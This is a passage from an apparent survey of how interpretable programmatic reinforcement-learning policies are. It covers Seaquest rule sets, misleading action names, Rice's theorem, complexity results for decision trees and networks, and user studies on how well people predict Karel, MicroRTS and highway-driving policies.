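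In Seaquest, the networks appear to account for much of the agent's score. NEXUS scored 2,229 points on average with the four rules, while NUDGE scored 47. In Kangaroo, another Atari game, NUDGE did better, with 1,522 points against 1,030. Someone who has read the four rules can predict that the surfacing skill will take over when oxygen runs low, but not whether the submarine will go straight up or steer around a shark on the way. They also can't predict how long it will stay at the surface, because the agent chooses a skill again at every step, and the condition "oxygen is low" stops being true once the tank has refilled a little.

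The second version of NEXUS has the lowest counts in the table, but its readers can predict less of what it does. Its rules always permit fighting. They also permit rescuing when a diver is available, and surfacing when oxygen is low or all divers are on board. When the rules permit several skills at once, another neural network chooses among them. In play, that network chose rescuing in only about 30% of the steps in which the rules permitted it, and surfacing in about 70%.

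Emunds and colleagues claim to explain why the agent selects a skill and what they trained the skill to achieve, but they explicitly exclude how the network carries it out. They leave a study of whether people understand NEXUS agents to future work. The rules are still useful because they list the agent's current goals, which is more than most neural policies offer. But the count of four rules measures the complexity of the goals, not of the networks that produce most of the behaviour.

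### Names that promise too much

A reader of the four Seaquest rules relies heavily on the names of the skills, and such names can mislead. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott called this problem "wishful mnemonics". He criticized programmers who gave a procedure a name such as UNDERSTAND and then credited their program with understanding. He advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the procedure understood something.

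The skill "fight enemies" has a mildly misleading name. GPT-4o, the language model that drafted the skills, proposed a reward for every drop in the number of enemies. Emunds and colleagues replaced this with a reward of 1 when the game score rises and a penalty of 1 when the submarine loses a life. The penalty came from a separate skill for avoiding obstacles, which they dropped. "Score points and stay alive" would be a more accurate name. Shooting enemies is a good way to score points, so the original name has some basis, but it could mislead a reader about what the submarine does when keeping away is safer than attacking.

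NUDGE provides a clearer example. Delfosse and colleagues explain that they gave the actions descriptive names for clarity, such as "right, to the key" instead of "right 1". In their game 3Fishes, the agent is a fish that has to eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. Two of the rules they print, with plain words in place of the logical notation, are:

```
0.445  down, to dodge:  the other fish is bigger and is on the left
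0.601  up, to eat:      the other fish is bigger and is on the left
```

The first two rules have identical conditions. A fish that swims up in this situation is not about to eat anything, because the other fish is bigger. A third rule, "left, to eat", requires the other fish to be close and on the left but has no condition on its size. With neutral labels like McDermott's, a reader would notice at once that the first two rules conflict. The descriptive names make them look like separate parts of a sensible plan. Delfosse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people can fully understand the rules that define each action.

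Names can mislead even when whoever chose them wasn't being wishful. Emunds and colleagues reprint a decision tree for Pong from an earlier method, SCoBots. Its actions are LEFT, RIGHT and NOOP, which means "do nothing", but a paddle in Pong moves only up and down. The reader has to find out elsewhere whether LEFT means up or down. Accurate names don't always help either. One test in the same tree subtracts the vertical position of the opponent's paddle from the horizontal position of the ball and checks whether the result is at most −1.46. Both quantities are familiar, but it is hard to see what their difference represents.

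### Questions that no method can answer for every program

A reader who can't work out what a policy does could use a computer to analyse it, but there is a limit in principle to what such analysis can do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

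The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish running. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a driving program will ever brake. For any program P, we could write a driving program that runs P to the end and then brakes. This new program brakes if and only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes, which contradicts Turing's result.

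Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent someone from settling a question about a particular program. Verma and colleagues, for example, proved a limit on jumps in their acceleration command. The theorem also does not apply to sufficiently restricted languages. A decision tree has no loops, so a computer can check each branch. For the Mountain Car formulas, ordinary algebra is enough.

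Loops don't cause this problem if the number of possible states is finite. The seven-line Maze program never moves a marker, so its state consists only of Karel's square, Karel's direction and the current line of the program. On an 8 × 8 grid, that makes 64 × 4 × 7 = 1,792 possible states. If the program is still running after 1,792 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever. A program that also places markers has far more possible states, because even with at most one marker per square, the markers can be arranged in about 18 quintillion ways. A question that is decidable in theory can therefore be infeasible to answer in practice.

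Most reinforcement learning tasks also stop after a set number of steps. As long as each decision finishes, anyone can find out what happens from a particular starting state by running the agent. Rice's theorem therefore has little bearing on decision trees and small domain-specific languages. It matters more for policies written in Python and for questions about all possible inputs.

### Hard questions about simple models

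Even when a computer can answer a question in principle, doing so may take far too long. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) count one type of model as more interpretable than another, for a particular question, if that question is computationally easier to answer about the first type.

The Seaquest rules can illustrate their questions. Suppose that oxygen is fine, some divers are still missing, an enemy is close and a diver is available, so the agent fights. One question is how few facts would have to change for it to do something else. Here the answer is one, since low oxygen would make it surface. Another is whether some of the facts are enough to determine the decision. The first three are, because the agent fights whether or not a diver is available. A harder version is to find the smallest set of facts that is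 enough. The last question is how many ways of filling in unknown facts lead to the same decision. If the reader knows only that oxygen is fine and some divers are missing, the agent fights in three of the four remaining cases.

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard each question is to answer for decision trees, for linear rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and for ReLU networks. In the following table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

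| Question | Decision trees | Linear rules | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these facts settle the decision? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions lead to this decision? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

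The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

These results support the common view that trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they do not show whether trees or linear rules are easier to interpret. For a linear rule, a computer can find the smallest decisive set of facts by ranking them by how strongly each favours the decision and taking them from the top. A tree has no such ranking, because the importance of one fact depends on the others. Counting cases is easier for a tree, because each branch covers a known number of them and the computer only has to add these numbers up. For a linear rule, it is as hard as counting all the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit.

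The classification describes how long a computer needs in the worst case. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are only 16 situations, so a person can go through them all whatever the type of model. A question classed as easy can still take a person days if the tree is big. Barceló and colleagues consider only yes-or-no inputs and single decisions, and they do not claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability. A follow-up, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), extends the approach to questions about a model's overall logic. Neither paper covers what happens when a policy's decisions change its later inputs.

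The path through a decision tree can include tests that made no difference to the decision, though people often take the whole path as the explanation. Suppose a tree for the submarine first asks whether all divers are on board. If they are, the submarine surfaces. If not, the tree asks whether oxygen is low, and the submarine surfaces if it is. A submarine that is low on oxygen and missing a diver follows the path "not all divers on board, oxygen low". The test for divers is irrelevant here, because with low oxygen the submarine would have surfaced either way. Someone reading the path may wrongly conclude that it surfaced partly because a diver was missing.

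Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) call this problem path explanation redundancy and, in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, present several ways to compute explanations without the unnecessary tests. The redundancy is obvious in the Pong tree, where at least four tests lead to the same action whatever their result. One of them checks how far the ball has moved and returns RIGHT in both cases.

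A computer can simplify such a path by dropping one test at a time and checking whether the remaining tests still determine the decision, which is easy for trees. The simplified path contains no unnecessary tests, but it may not be the shortest possible explanation. A person who reads the printed tree without this help can find the correct action and still give the wrong reason for it.

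## How well do people predict what programmatic policies do?

Very few researchers have shown programmatic policies to people and checked what they understood. Three groups have come close, with 339 participants in total. Participants studied policies for balancing a pole, driving on a highway, moving Karel around a grid and playing MicroRTS. Bashir and colleagues, who tested the most policies, found that 75% of participants could pick out the behaviour of a five-line Karel program from a set of videos, but only 31% could do so for a fourteen-line Karel program.

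The experiments measured perceived interpretability and behavioural prediction. Perceived interpretability is how interpretable readers say a policy is, usually on a numerical scale. To test behavioural prediction, researchers ask readers what the agent will do and score their answers against what it does. A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on the other, because a reader can be confident about a program but predict its behaviour wrongly, or predict correctly from a program they dislike.

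### Working out one action

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) tested the easiest kind of prediction, what the agent will do in one given state. The researchers gave 15 people a decision tree, a decision list and a simplified neural network, each a policy for CartPole. A decision list is a tree in which every test has an action on one side and the next test on the other, so it reads as a chain of "if" and "otherwise if". For each policy, participants saw five states and traced the policy by hand to predict the action. They then rated statements such as "I understand the behavior represented within the model" on a seven-point scale. The researchers also timed them.

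Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished faster with them. The order of the three policies by completion time varied little between participants. The test statistic for completion times was 26, and it would have been 30 if the order had been the same for all 15 participants.

Silva and colleagues do not report how many predictions were correct. CartPole has only two actions, so a participant who guessed would get about half right. The published results therefore can't confirm that most people can follow a small tree without mistakes, though they probably can. The results do show that people work faster with a tree than with a network and like it better, which Saulières's survey summarises as trees being more interpretable.

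Silva and colleagues simplified the network in this comparison to make the arithmetic less frustrating, removing its nonlinear functions and limiting its weights to two possible values. Without nonlinear functions, the layers of a network collapse into one weighted sum for each action. Choosing the larger of two sums is the same as checking whether their difference is above zero, so the participants were in effect comparing an ordinary decision tree with an oblique tree that has a single test. They found the weighted sums slower and harder to follow, even with very simple weights. This fits what Bashir and colleagues expected, that most people would struggle with oblique trees, though some of the difficulty may have come from how the network was drawn. After the questionnaire, the participants saw the original network and consistently said they would have given up on it.

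Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about oblique tests. Their method, INTERPRETER, which produces the Python trees that Saulières describes, allows only the simplest kind of weighted sum, the difference between two variables. They argue that such tests remain easy to understand because a difference often represents a distance, such as how far a player has moved since the last frame. This is reasonable for differences that do represent distances, but the method considers every pair of variables, including unrelated ones such as the horizontal position of one object and the vertical position of another.

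For human evidence, Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 AI experts, who gave their opinion of the policies after being told that they need not read them carefully. Experts can judge surface legibility at a glance, such as whether code looks tidy and its variables have sensible names, but these opinions don't show whether they would have predicted the agent's actions correctly.

### Predicting the next few actions

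*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger experiment that did score the predictions. The researchers recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $4 for a session that averaged 18 minutes. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) describes the same experiment more fully.

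The agent was a car on a simulated three-lane highway. Its policy was a decision tree with seven tests, of which the car uses three for any one decision. Each participant saw this policy in one of four formats:

- a diagram of the tree
- a program made of "if" and "else" statements
- a paragraph of text generated from the tree
- a modified text with simpler wording and indentation

All four contained the same tests and actions, so any difference in results had to come from the presentation or from who happened to receive each one.

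Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and, after each clip, chose what the car would do next from five options, one of which was "none of the above". An option could combine several actions, such as moving right and speeding up. Someone who guessed would get an average of 0.8 out of four questions right. Participants also stated how confident they were in each answer. They then received the policy and answered the same four questions again.

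The researchers combined accuracy and confidence in a single score. Confidence runs from 0.2 to 1 and counts as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. The score is the total after reading the policy minus the total before:

score = Σ (confidence after × correctness after) − Σ (confidence before × correctness before),

where correctness is +1 or −1. A participant who is wrong at first with a confidence of 0.6, and then right with a confidence of 0.8, gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points on that question. One who is right both times but whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 1 gains 0.4. The score can therefore improve even if the predictions do not, which makes the plain number of correct answers the better measure of understanding.

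On that measure, the tree diagram worked best. In the statistical model, its readers got 1.26 more answers right out of four than readers of the modified text, and 1.14 more than readers of the basic text. On the combined score, which ranges from −8 to 8, the tree scored 2.5 points higher than the modified text, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the modified text.

Participants rated the modified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, although its readers had gained less on the combined score than readers of either. They also found the program harder to use than any other format. One participant called it "functionally useless", and another complained that it had led them to second-guess their first choice.

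The program and the tree applied the same seven tests with identical logic, but participants rated the program poorly and found the tree diagram easier to use. This matters for any general claim about programmatic policies, because writing the policy as a program did not make it approachable, at least for these readers.

Tambwekar and colleagues report that people with little computer science experience scored better with the modified text than with the tree or the program, and that more experience shifted both performance and preference towards the tree and the program. This is hard to reconcile with the tree's overall advantage, since only 46 of the 231 participants had any such experience. The regression models used in the study may explain the discrepancy. They let the effect of a format vary with experience, so the main estimate for a format can describe readers at one particular level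 of experience instead of the average participant. If that happened here, the advantage of 1.26 answers may hold for only some of the readers.

People's ratings of a policy can also depend on how a single run ends. For some participants, the introductory video ended with the car reaching a finish line, and for others it ended in a crash, although the same policy produced both videos. Those who saw the car succeed had a more positive attitude towards the agent, but the researchers found no such effect on how well people predicted its actions.

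The policy was probably easier to read than most. Tambwekar and Gombolay took it from a collection of 200 driving policies that people had built from a short list of ready-made conditions and actions. No search algorithm was involved, so the policy had none of the odd constants or redundant steps that searches tend to produce.

### Matching Karel programs to videos

Bashir and colleagues tested algorithm-generated programs. To check an automatic interpretability score called LINT against human data, they recruited readers through the mailing lists of two computing science departments in different countries. Readers from one department were given programs for Karel, and readers from the other were given programs for MicroRTS. The 33 Karel readers were 23 years old on average and rated their programming experience at 2.68 on a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert).

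Every participant read a tutorial on the task and its language and answered review questions. For each program, they rated its interpretability from 1 to 5, then watched several videos of an agent at work and chose the one that best matched the program.

| Karel program | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | 4.03 | 69% |
| TopOff | 3.09 | 31% |
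| FourCorners | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | 2.53 | 66% |

The published averages are consistent with 32 answers to each question, one fewer than the number of participants. On that count, 24 participants chose correctly for StairClimber and 10 for TopOff.

Ratings and choices agree for the top two programs in the table. StairClimber is a loop around four actions, and Maze is the seven-line program that follows a wall. Readers rated both significantly higher than the other three, and most readers chose the right video.

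Among the lower-rated programs, readers' ratings did not match how well they did. They gave Seeder the worst rating but did about as well on it as on Maze. They rated TopOff slightly better than FourCorners and Seeder but did significantly worse on it than on every other program. Someone who used the ratings to find the program that people misunderstand most would have picked Seeder instead of TopOff.

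In TopOff, some squares in the bottom row of a 12 × 12 grid hold a marker, and Karel has to put a second marker on each of them. With plain words in place of Karel's keywords, the program is:

```
1   take one step forward
2   repeat 10 times:
3       if this square holds a marker:
4           while the square to the right is free:
5               take one step forward
6               take one step forward
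7           put down a marker
8           while the square to the left is blocked:
9               turn left
10              take one step forward
11              turn left
12              take one step forward
13              turn right
14      take one step forward
```

Lines 4 to 6 and 8 to 13 look as if they send Karel on detours. But suppose that Karel starts at the left end of the row and faces along it. The edge of the grid is then always on its right and open ground is always on its left. The test in line 4 fails every time, and so does the test in line 8. Nine of the fourteen lines have no effect, and the program does the same as this one:

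```
take one step forward
repeat 10 times:
    if this square holds a marker:
        put down a marker
    take one step forward
```

Karel walks along the row and adds a marker wherever it finds one. It never checks the first square or the last. To see this in the original program, a reader has to track which way Karel is facing and notice that two loops never run. Someone who assumed that every line had a purpose would expect a much more complicated walk. The search that wrote the program could leave useless lines in because they do not lower the reward.

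Seeder has a different difficulty. The task is to put a marker on every square of an 8 × 8 grid, and the program makes Karel take ten steps forward in a row. Karel will hit a wall before finishing, and the code doesn't show what happens then. This may be why readers gave the program a low rating. Several of them told Bashir and colleagues that they could easily rule out some of the videos, so Seeder's 66% may overstate how many people understood it.

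A general weakness of the task is that readers only had to recognise a video, not produce a prediction. They could rule out a video if a single action in it contradicted the program. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that good wrong answers are hard to design. If the wrong videos were easier to rule out for one program than for another, the scores partly reflect the choice of videos.

### A strategy game with some useless code

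The 60 MicroRTS readers were less experienced than the Karel readers, at 1.78 on the same four-point scale. The MicroRTS language is unlike most common programming languages, so Bashir and colleagues gave them a worked example before the test. The participants read two eleven-line programs, which an algorithm had developed by playing against itself, and a longer version of each.

The researchers made the longer versions by obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. They inserted useless instructions until each program had 23 lines. For example, some of the added lines tell workers to train soldiers, and the game skips these lines.

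| MicroRTS program | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|
| First program, original | 3.90 | 56% |
| First program, obfuscated | 3.40 | 49% |
| Second program, original | 3.90 | 59% |
| Second program, obfuscated | 3.19 | 40% |

The original programs received almost the same rating as Karel's Maze program, but more than 40% of readers chose the wrong video. The first of them shows how a short and tidy program can mislead:

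```
1   for each unit:
2       for each unit:
3           harvest(2)
4           idle()
5       train(Light, Up, 25)
6       train(Worker, Right, 4)
7       attack(Closest)
8       for each unit:
9           train(Heavy, Up, 3)
10      for each unit:
11          build(Barracks, Up, 1)
```

A unit keeps the first action it receives in a time step, so its behavior depends on which instruction assigns it an action first. Line 3 sends two workers to gather resources. Line 4 is described as an order to stay idle and attack any enemy that comes within range. If this order takes effect at once, no soldier will carry out the attack in line 7. If it takes effect only when an enemy is already in range, the soldiers will go out and fight. The second reading is more likely, because the published grammar has an instruction called `attackIfInRange` but none called `idle`. Unless the tutorial explained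 which reading is correct, two readers could understand every word of the program and still expect very different matches.

The order of the lines can also mislead readers. Instructions inside an inner loop take priority over those outside it, so for a free worker, building a barracks in line 11 can come before attacking in line 7. An experienced programmer might work this out from the rule about loops, but it would be hard for a near-beginner who has just read a tutorial.

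Obfuscation significantly lowered the ratings of both programs. The number of correct choices also fell, from 35 to 31 for the first program and from 37 to 25 for the second, but these falls were not statistically significant. These counts are calculated from the published percentages, assuming 63 answers, which fits the percentages but again differs slightly from the stated number of participants.

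The study shows that useless code makes programs look worse to readers, but leaves open how much it harms their predictions. A loss of 12 correct readers out of 37 would be serious if it were real. Choosing among videos is a cruder measure than a five-point rating because each answer is only right or wrong, so the study would need more readers to detect a change of the same importance. Every participant also saw both versions of each program in random order, so what they learned from one may have helped them with the other.

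### How many readers knew the answer?

Bashir and colleagues do not state how many videos there were to choose from in each question, so we don't know what score guessing would achieve. Without that baseline, a score of 56% means little.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share *k* of readers know the answer and that everyone else guesses blindly among *m* videos. The proportion of correct choices is then

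*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*,

which gives

*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*)/(1 − 1/*m*).

For the first MicroRTS program, *p* is 0.556. With three videos, *k* is 0.33, so only a third of the readers would have known the answer. With five, *k* rises to 0.44. The table gives *k* for all nine programs.

| Program | Right video | Knew the answer, if there were 3 videos | Knew the answer, if there were 5 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
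| StairClimber | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Maze | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Seeder | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| FourCorners | 56% | 34% | 45% |
| TopOff | 31% | 0% | 14% |
| First MicroRTS program | 56% | 33% | 44% |
| First, obfuscated | 49% | 24% | 37% |
| Second MicroRTS program | 59% | 38% | 48% |
| Second, obfuscated | 40% | 10% | 25% |

These estimates are rough. Readers who could rule out one video had better odds than blind guessers, which means that fewer of them knew the answer than the table suggests. A wrong video that looked especially convincing would have had the opposite effect. The numbers of readers were also small. For TopOff, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 49%, so its score is compatible with pure guessing among three, four or five videos. (The margins that Bashir and colleagues print next to these scores are narrower. They call them 95% intervals, but their width is that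 of 90% intervals.)

Even on the more generous assumption, fewer than half of the readers knew what either original MicroRTS program would do, although they had given both an average rating of 3.9 out of 5. More than half knew what StairClimber would do, and more than half knew what Maze would do, on either assumption. These two Karel programs are also the shortest of the nine, at five and seven lines, and Karel's instructions hide far less detail than those of MicroRTS.

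Some of the failures may be due to the readers. Bashir and colleagues do not break their results down by programming experience, so nobody can tell whether the more experienced participants did better. The highway experiment gives some reason to think they did. A claim that is false for students given a short tutorial could still be true for engineers who use the language every day, but nobody has tested it on them yet.

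### Why ratings are a poor substitute

In both experiments that scored behaviour, relying on the ratings would have led a researcher to a wrong choice. In the highway study, the researcher would have given people the modified text, although the tree improved their predictions more. In Karel, the researcher would have picked Seeder as the hardest program, but readers did worst on TopOff.

One reason is that people rate a program by what they notice. Seeder has loops inside loops and an instruction to walk further than the grid allows, so readers can tell that something in it is difficult. In the MicroRTS program above, every line is short and every name is familiar, so a reader can misjudge the order of priority without noticing. The timing of the questions may have made this worse, because Bashir and colleagues always asked for the rating before readers saw the videos and had a chance to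 find out that they were unsure.

Ratings do carry some information. StairClimber and Maze came first on both measures, and the obfuscated programs had lower averages than the originals on both. A very low rating is a good reason to look for a clearer program. But these are averages over all readers, and Bashir and colleagues do not report whether the readers who rated a program highly were also the ones who chose the right video. Someone would need to know that before trusting a single engineer who reads a policy and calls it clear.

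### What nobody asked readers to do

The longest program that any of these participants read had 23 lines, about half of them padding. Nobody tested a program of several hundred lines, or one whose parts depend on each other across several pages, so the results may not hold for longer programs. Among the Karel programs, the two shortest had the highest scores, but there were only five programs and they also differed in many other ways, so length may not be the reason.

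None of these studies asked readers to predict a whole episode in advance. Silva and colleagues asked for one action at a time, and Tambwekar and colleagues asked for the next few. Bashir and colleagues showed videos of longer stretches of behaviour, but readers only had to recognise the right one. A reader who knows that Karel stays in the bottom row in TopOff can rule out every video in which it leaves that row, even if they haven't realised that it skips the squares at both ends. Asking that reader to write down the final position of every marker would reveal the mistake.

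All the questions also concerned the conditions the policies were made for. No experiment changed the grid, the traffic or the opponent so that the policy failed, then asked readers whether they had foreseen the failure. Yet foreseeing failures, like that of the two-branch Mountain Car rule with a stronger engine, is a main reason to want a readable policy.

It is also unclear how much people gained from reading the policies. Michie's criterion calls for a comparison with people who only watch the agent, but Bashir and colleagues had no group that worked without the program. The highway experiment came closer, because participants made their first predictions after watching the car and before seeing its policy. But they then answered the same questions about the same clips, and some might have improved on a second attempt anyway. No group tried twice without the policy, so we can't tell how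 much a second attempt alone would have helped.

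## How long can a program get before readers lose track of it?

Many programmatic policies are far longer than those that researchers have tested on readers. Length matters less to someone who needs to work out a single action than to someone who wants to understand the whole policy.

### One path and the whole program

In a balanced decision tree of depth 10, every path from the top to an action passes through ten tests. The top level has one test, and each further level has twice as many as the one above it, so the tree contains

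1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

tests. A reader who spends five seconds on each test can find any one action in under a minute. Reading the whole tree at that speed takes 85 minutes, and by then the reader has passed 1,024 separate endings and probably forgotten most of them. An eleventh level would add five seconds to each decision but double the time for the whole tree. This is why Kohler and colleagues score a policy's size in bytes separately from the time a computer needs to choose one action.

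The same number of tests can be much harder to follow if they are arranged differently. In a decision list of 1,023 tests, a reader may have to check every one to find a single action. With loops, the reader may have to trace more lines than the program contains. To find where the seven-line Maze program takes Karel in 15 forward steps, a reader has to trace at least 60 lines, because each step uses at least four.

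### How size affects speed and accuracy

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people get slower and make more mistakes as a model needs more operations to produce an answer. In a decision tree, each test takes three operations: looking up a variable, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the variable with a threshold. Two more operations finish the path, so an answer at depth *d* takes 3*d* + 2 operations, or 17 at depth 5 and 32 at depth 10.

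The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who had passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Each participant received a decision tree, a linear model and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data. For each model, they worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then said what it would be after a small change to that input. For the linear model and the network, a worksheet guided them through the arithmetic.

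| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Linear model | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants who guessed would get half of the single answers right. If everyone who could not work out the tree's first answer guessed, only about 54% of participants worked it out.

People took longer as the number of operations rose, whether the model was a tree, a linear model or a network. Some needed more than half an hour for a network. Accuracy fell clearly only for trees, but the linear models and networks covered a narrower range of sizes, which may have hidden a similar effect.

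Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. But only the neural networks were that large, so the researchers could not separate the effect of size from that of model type. Even if the limit is real, it applies to following a single decision through the model. Reaching an answer at depth 32 in a decision tree takes 98 operations, but a balanced tree of that depth has more than four billion tests.

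Readers also find some additions harder than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and did not take too long over any answer. Participants were asked what the rules recommended, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or whether changing one fact would affect the recommendation.

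Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed to answer correctly. Each extra concept, such as a combination of conditions that appears in several rules, added about six seconds. Going from two lines to ten therefore added roughly ten seconds, while going from one concept to five added more than twenty. Repeating the same condition in more lines had no reliable effect.

None of these additions significantly reduced accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so participants probably handled the added difficulty by taking more time. A reader who has to decide quickly would not have that time. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), simulated readers with limited effort to spend did better with explanations that needed fewer operations, while those without a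 limit did equally well with longer ones.

Layout can matter as much as length. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) reports that people took over 40 seconds on average to answer a question when the rules did not line up the same features, and under 30 when they did. Accuracy was close to 100% either way.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) varied size again and also tested memory. Its 340 participants predicted how an AI system would classify wines or mushrooms. Some learned from a decision tree with either two or three levels. The third level made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because it adds at most one test to a path.

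Hiding the tree made a much bigger difference. When participants could see it, they correctly predicted 79% of the mushroom classifications and 75% of the wine classifications. From memory, they got 64% right in both cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who had learned from a list of weights did about as well without the list as with it. So even a tree with at most seven tests can be hard to remember, though people can follow it on the page. These results leave out another 300 people, whom Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded for failing a basic comprehension check.

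All of these experiments concern classifiers or sets of rules, where a mistake on one question does not affect the next. With a policy, one wrong prediction can leave the reader tracking the wrong state for the rest of the episode. If a reader predicts each action correctly 77% of the time and the mistakes are independent, they would get ten in a row right about 7% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, since an agent often faces similar states several times in a row, but the calculation suggests that readers will be less accurate over whole episodes than on single answers.

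### The search for a formula

Software companies use automatic tools to find code that people will struggle to understand, so researchers have looked for a formula to identify it. Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 candidate measures with the performance of 63 developers on comprehension tasks. None correlated significantly with how well the developers understood the code, according to *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020).

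The candidate measures of code understandability included the number of lines, the readability of the comments and the developer's own experience. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) reports that combining several measures captured understandability better than using one, but still not fully.

Another of the 121 candidates, cyclomatic complexity, shows why such formulas can fail. It counts the independent paths through a program, which for simple programs is the number of decisions plus one. A decision tree with two tests scores 3. The Collatz loop, with one loop and one "if", also scores 3, although it is far harder to predict.

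A newer measure, Cognitive Complexity, adds points for branches and loops, with extra points for nested ones. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* describes it as the only measure that researchers seem to have validated, since it predicts how long developers need to understand code and how they rate it. Neither result shows that developers understood the code correctly. Under its rules, the Maze program scores 7 and the Collatz loop only 4, yet most of Bashir and colleagues' readers recognised what the Maze program does.

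These formulas measure only the code, but the same code can be easy for one programmer and hard for another. *NRevisit* (2025) therefore proposes counting how often a programmer's eyes return to each part of the code. The counts correlated closely (0.91 to 0.99) with mental effort estimated from brain activity. Still, effort is different from understanding, because people can misread a program without noticing.

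### Is seven the limit?

Researchers often justify a size limit by appealing to short-term memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, a limit often given as seven plus or minus two. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), for example, takes five to nine as the limit of human understanding and criticises deep trees for exceeding it.

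Estimates of working memory capacity are uncertain. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) cite a capacity of four items, give or take one. In their experiment, they showed 15 people ten assignments such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then asked for the values. Participants remembered an average of 6.5 values when the variables were single letters and 7.2 when they were ordinary nouns. But five of the 15 averaged nine or more with both kinds of name, and the standard deviation was over three, so a limit that suits the average reader would be badly wrong for many others.

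It is also unclear what counts as one item. Miller's items can be chunks, groups of details that a person remembers as a unit. Someone who recognises the Maze program as wall-following can remember it as one chunk, while a beginner may have to remember each of its seven lines.

A more serious problem is that the limit applies to what people remember without looking. Someone following a printed tree only needs to keep their place, so a path of ten tests need not strain memory. Lage and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when their rule sets grew from two lines to ten. However, participants in the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues did worse when working from memory, even with trees of seven tests or fewer. Each test includes a variable, a threshold and two directions, so seven tests contain far more than seven details.

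Loops make readers remember details that are not on the page, such as the step count in the program that walks Karel around a square. The number of such details would be a better guide to memory load than the number of lines. Readers can also write these details down, although Crichton and colleagues did not allow this in their experiments. The number seven may be a reasonable warning for designers of policies that operators must remember, but it is not a threshold for understanding a printed program.

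### Why a policy may have to be long

Some policies are long only because of the way an algorithm built them. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, cite an early chess program whose explanations took the form of a decision tree so complex that chess experts had trouble understanding it. Their algorithm keeps trees small by adding a test only when the expected gain in the agent's future reward is large enough. In a task where a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, its trees had about a tenth as many nodes as those from an earlier method, and the agent earned more reward. Roth and colleagues assume that the smaller trees are easier to interpret, but they did not test this with readers.

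In some tasks, the agent must act differently at different times in the same place. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) studies maps divided into regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions. On one map, the shortest route crosses the same triangular region twice, first to the right and then to the left. A policy with one action per region cannot express this route.

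Their programs are a series of loops. Each loop sets which edge the agent heads for next and ends when the agent reaches a chosen edge. On a map with five regions, the agent has to spiral inwards to its target, and one loop with four rules is enough because the same rules apply on every lap.

Shabadi and colleagues prove that every map in their class with a reachable target has an optimal program, meaning one that uses the fewest moves, whose size is polynomial in the number of regions. A map with *n* regions has at most *n*² edges, and the program needs at most one loop for each edge. The first loop contains at most 12 instructions, the second at most 24, and so on. The total is therefore at most

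12 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*²) = 6*n*²(*n*² + 1),

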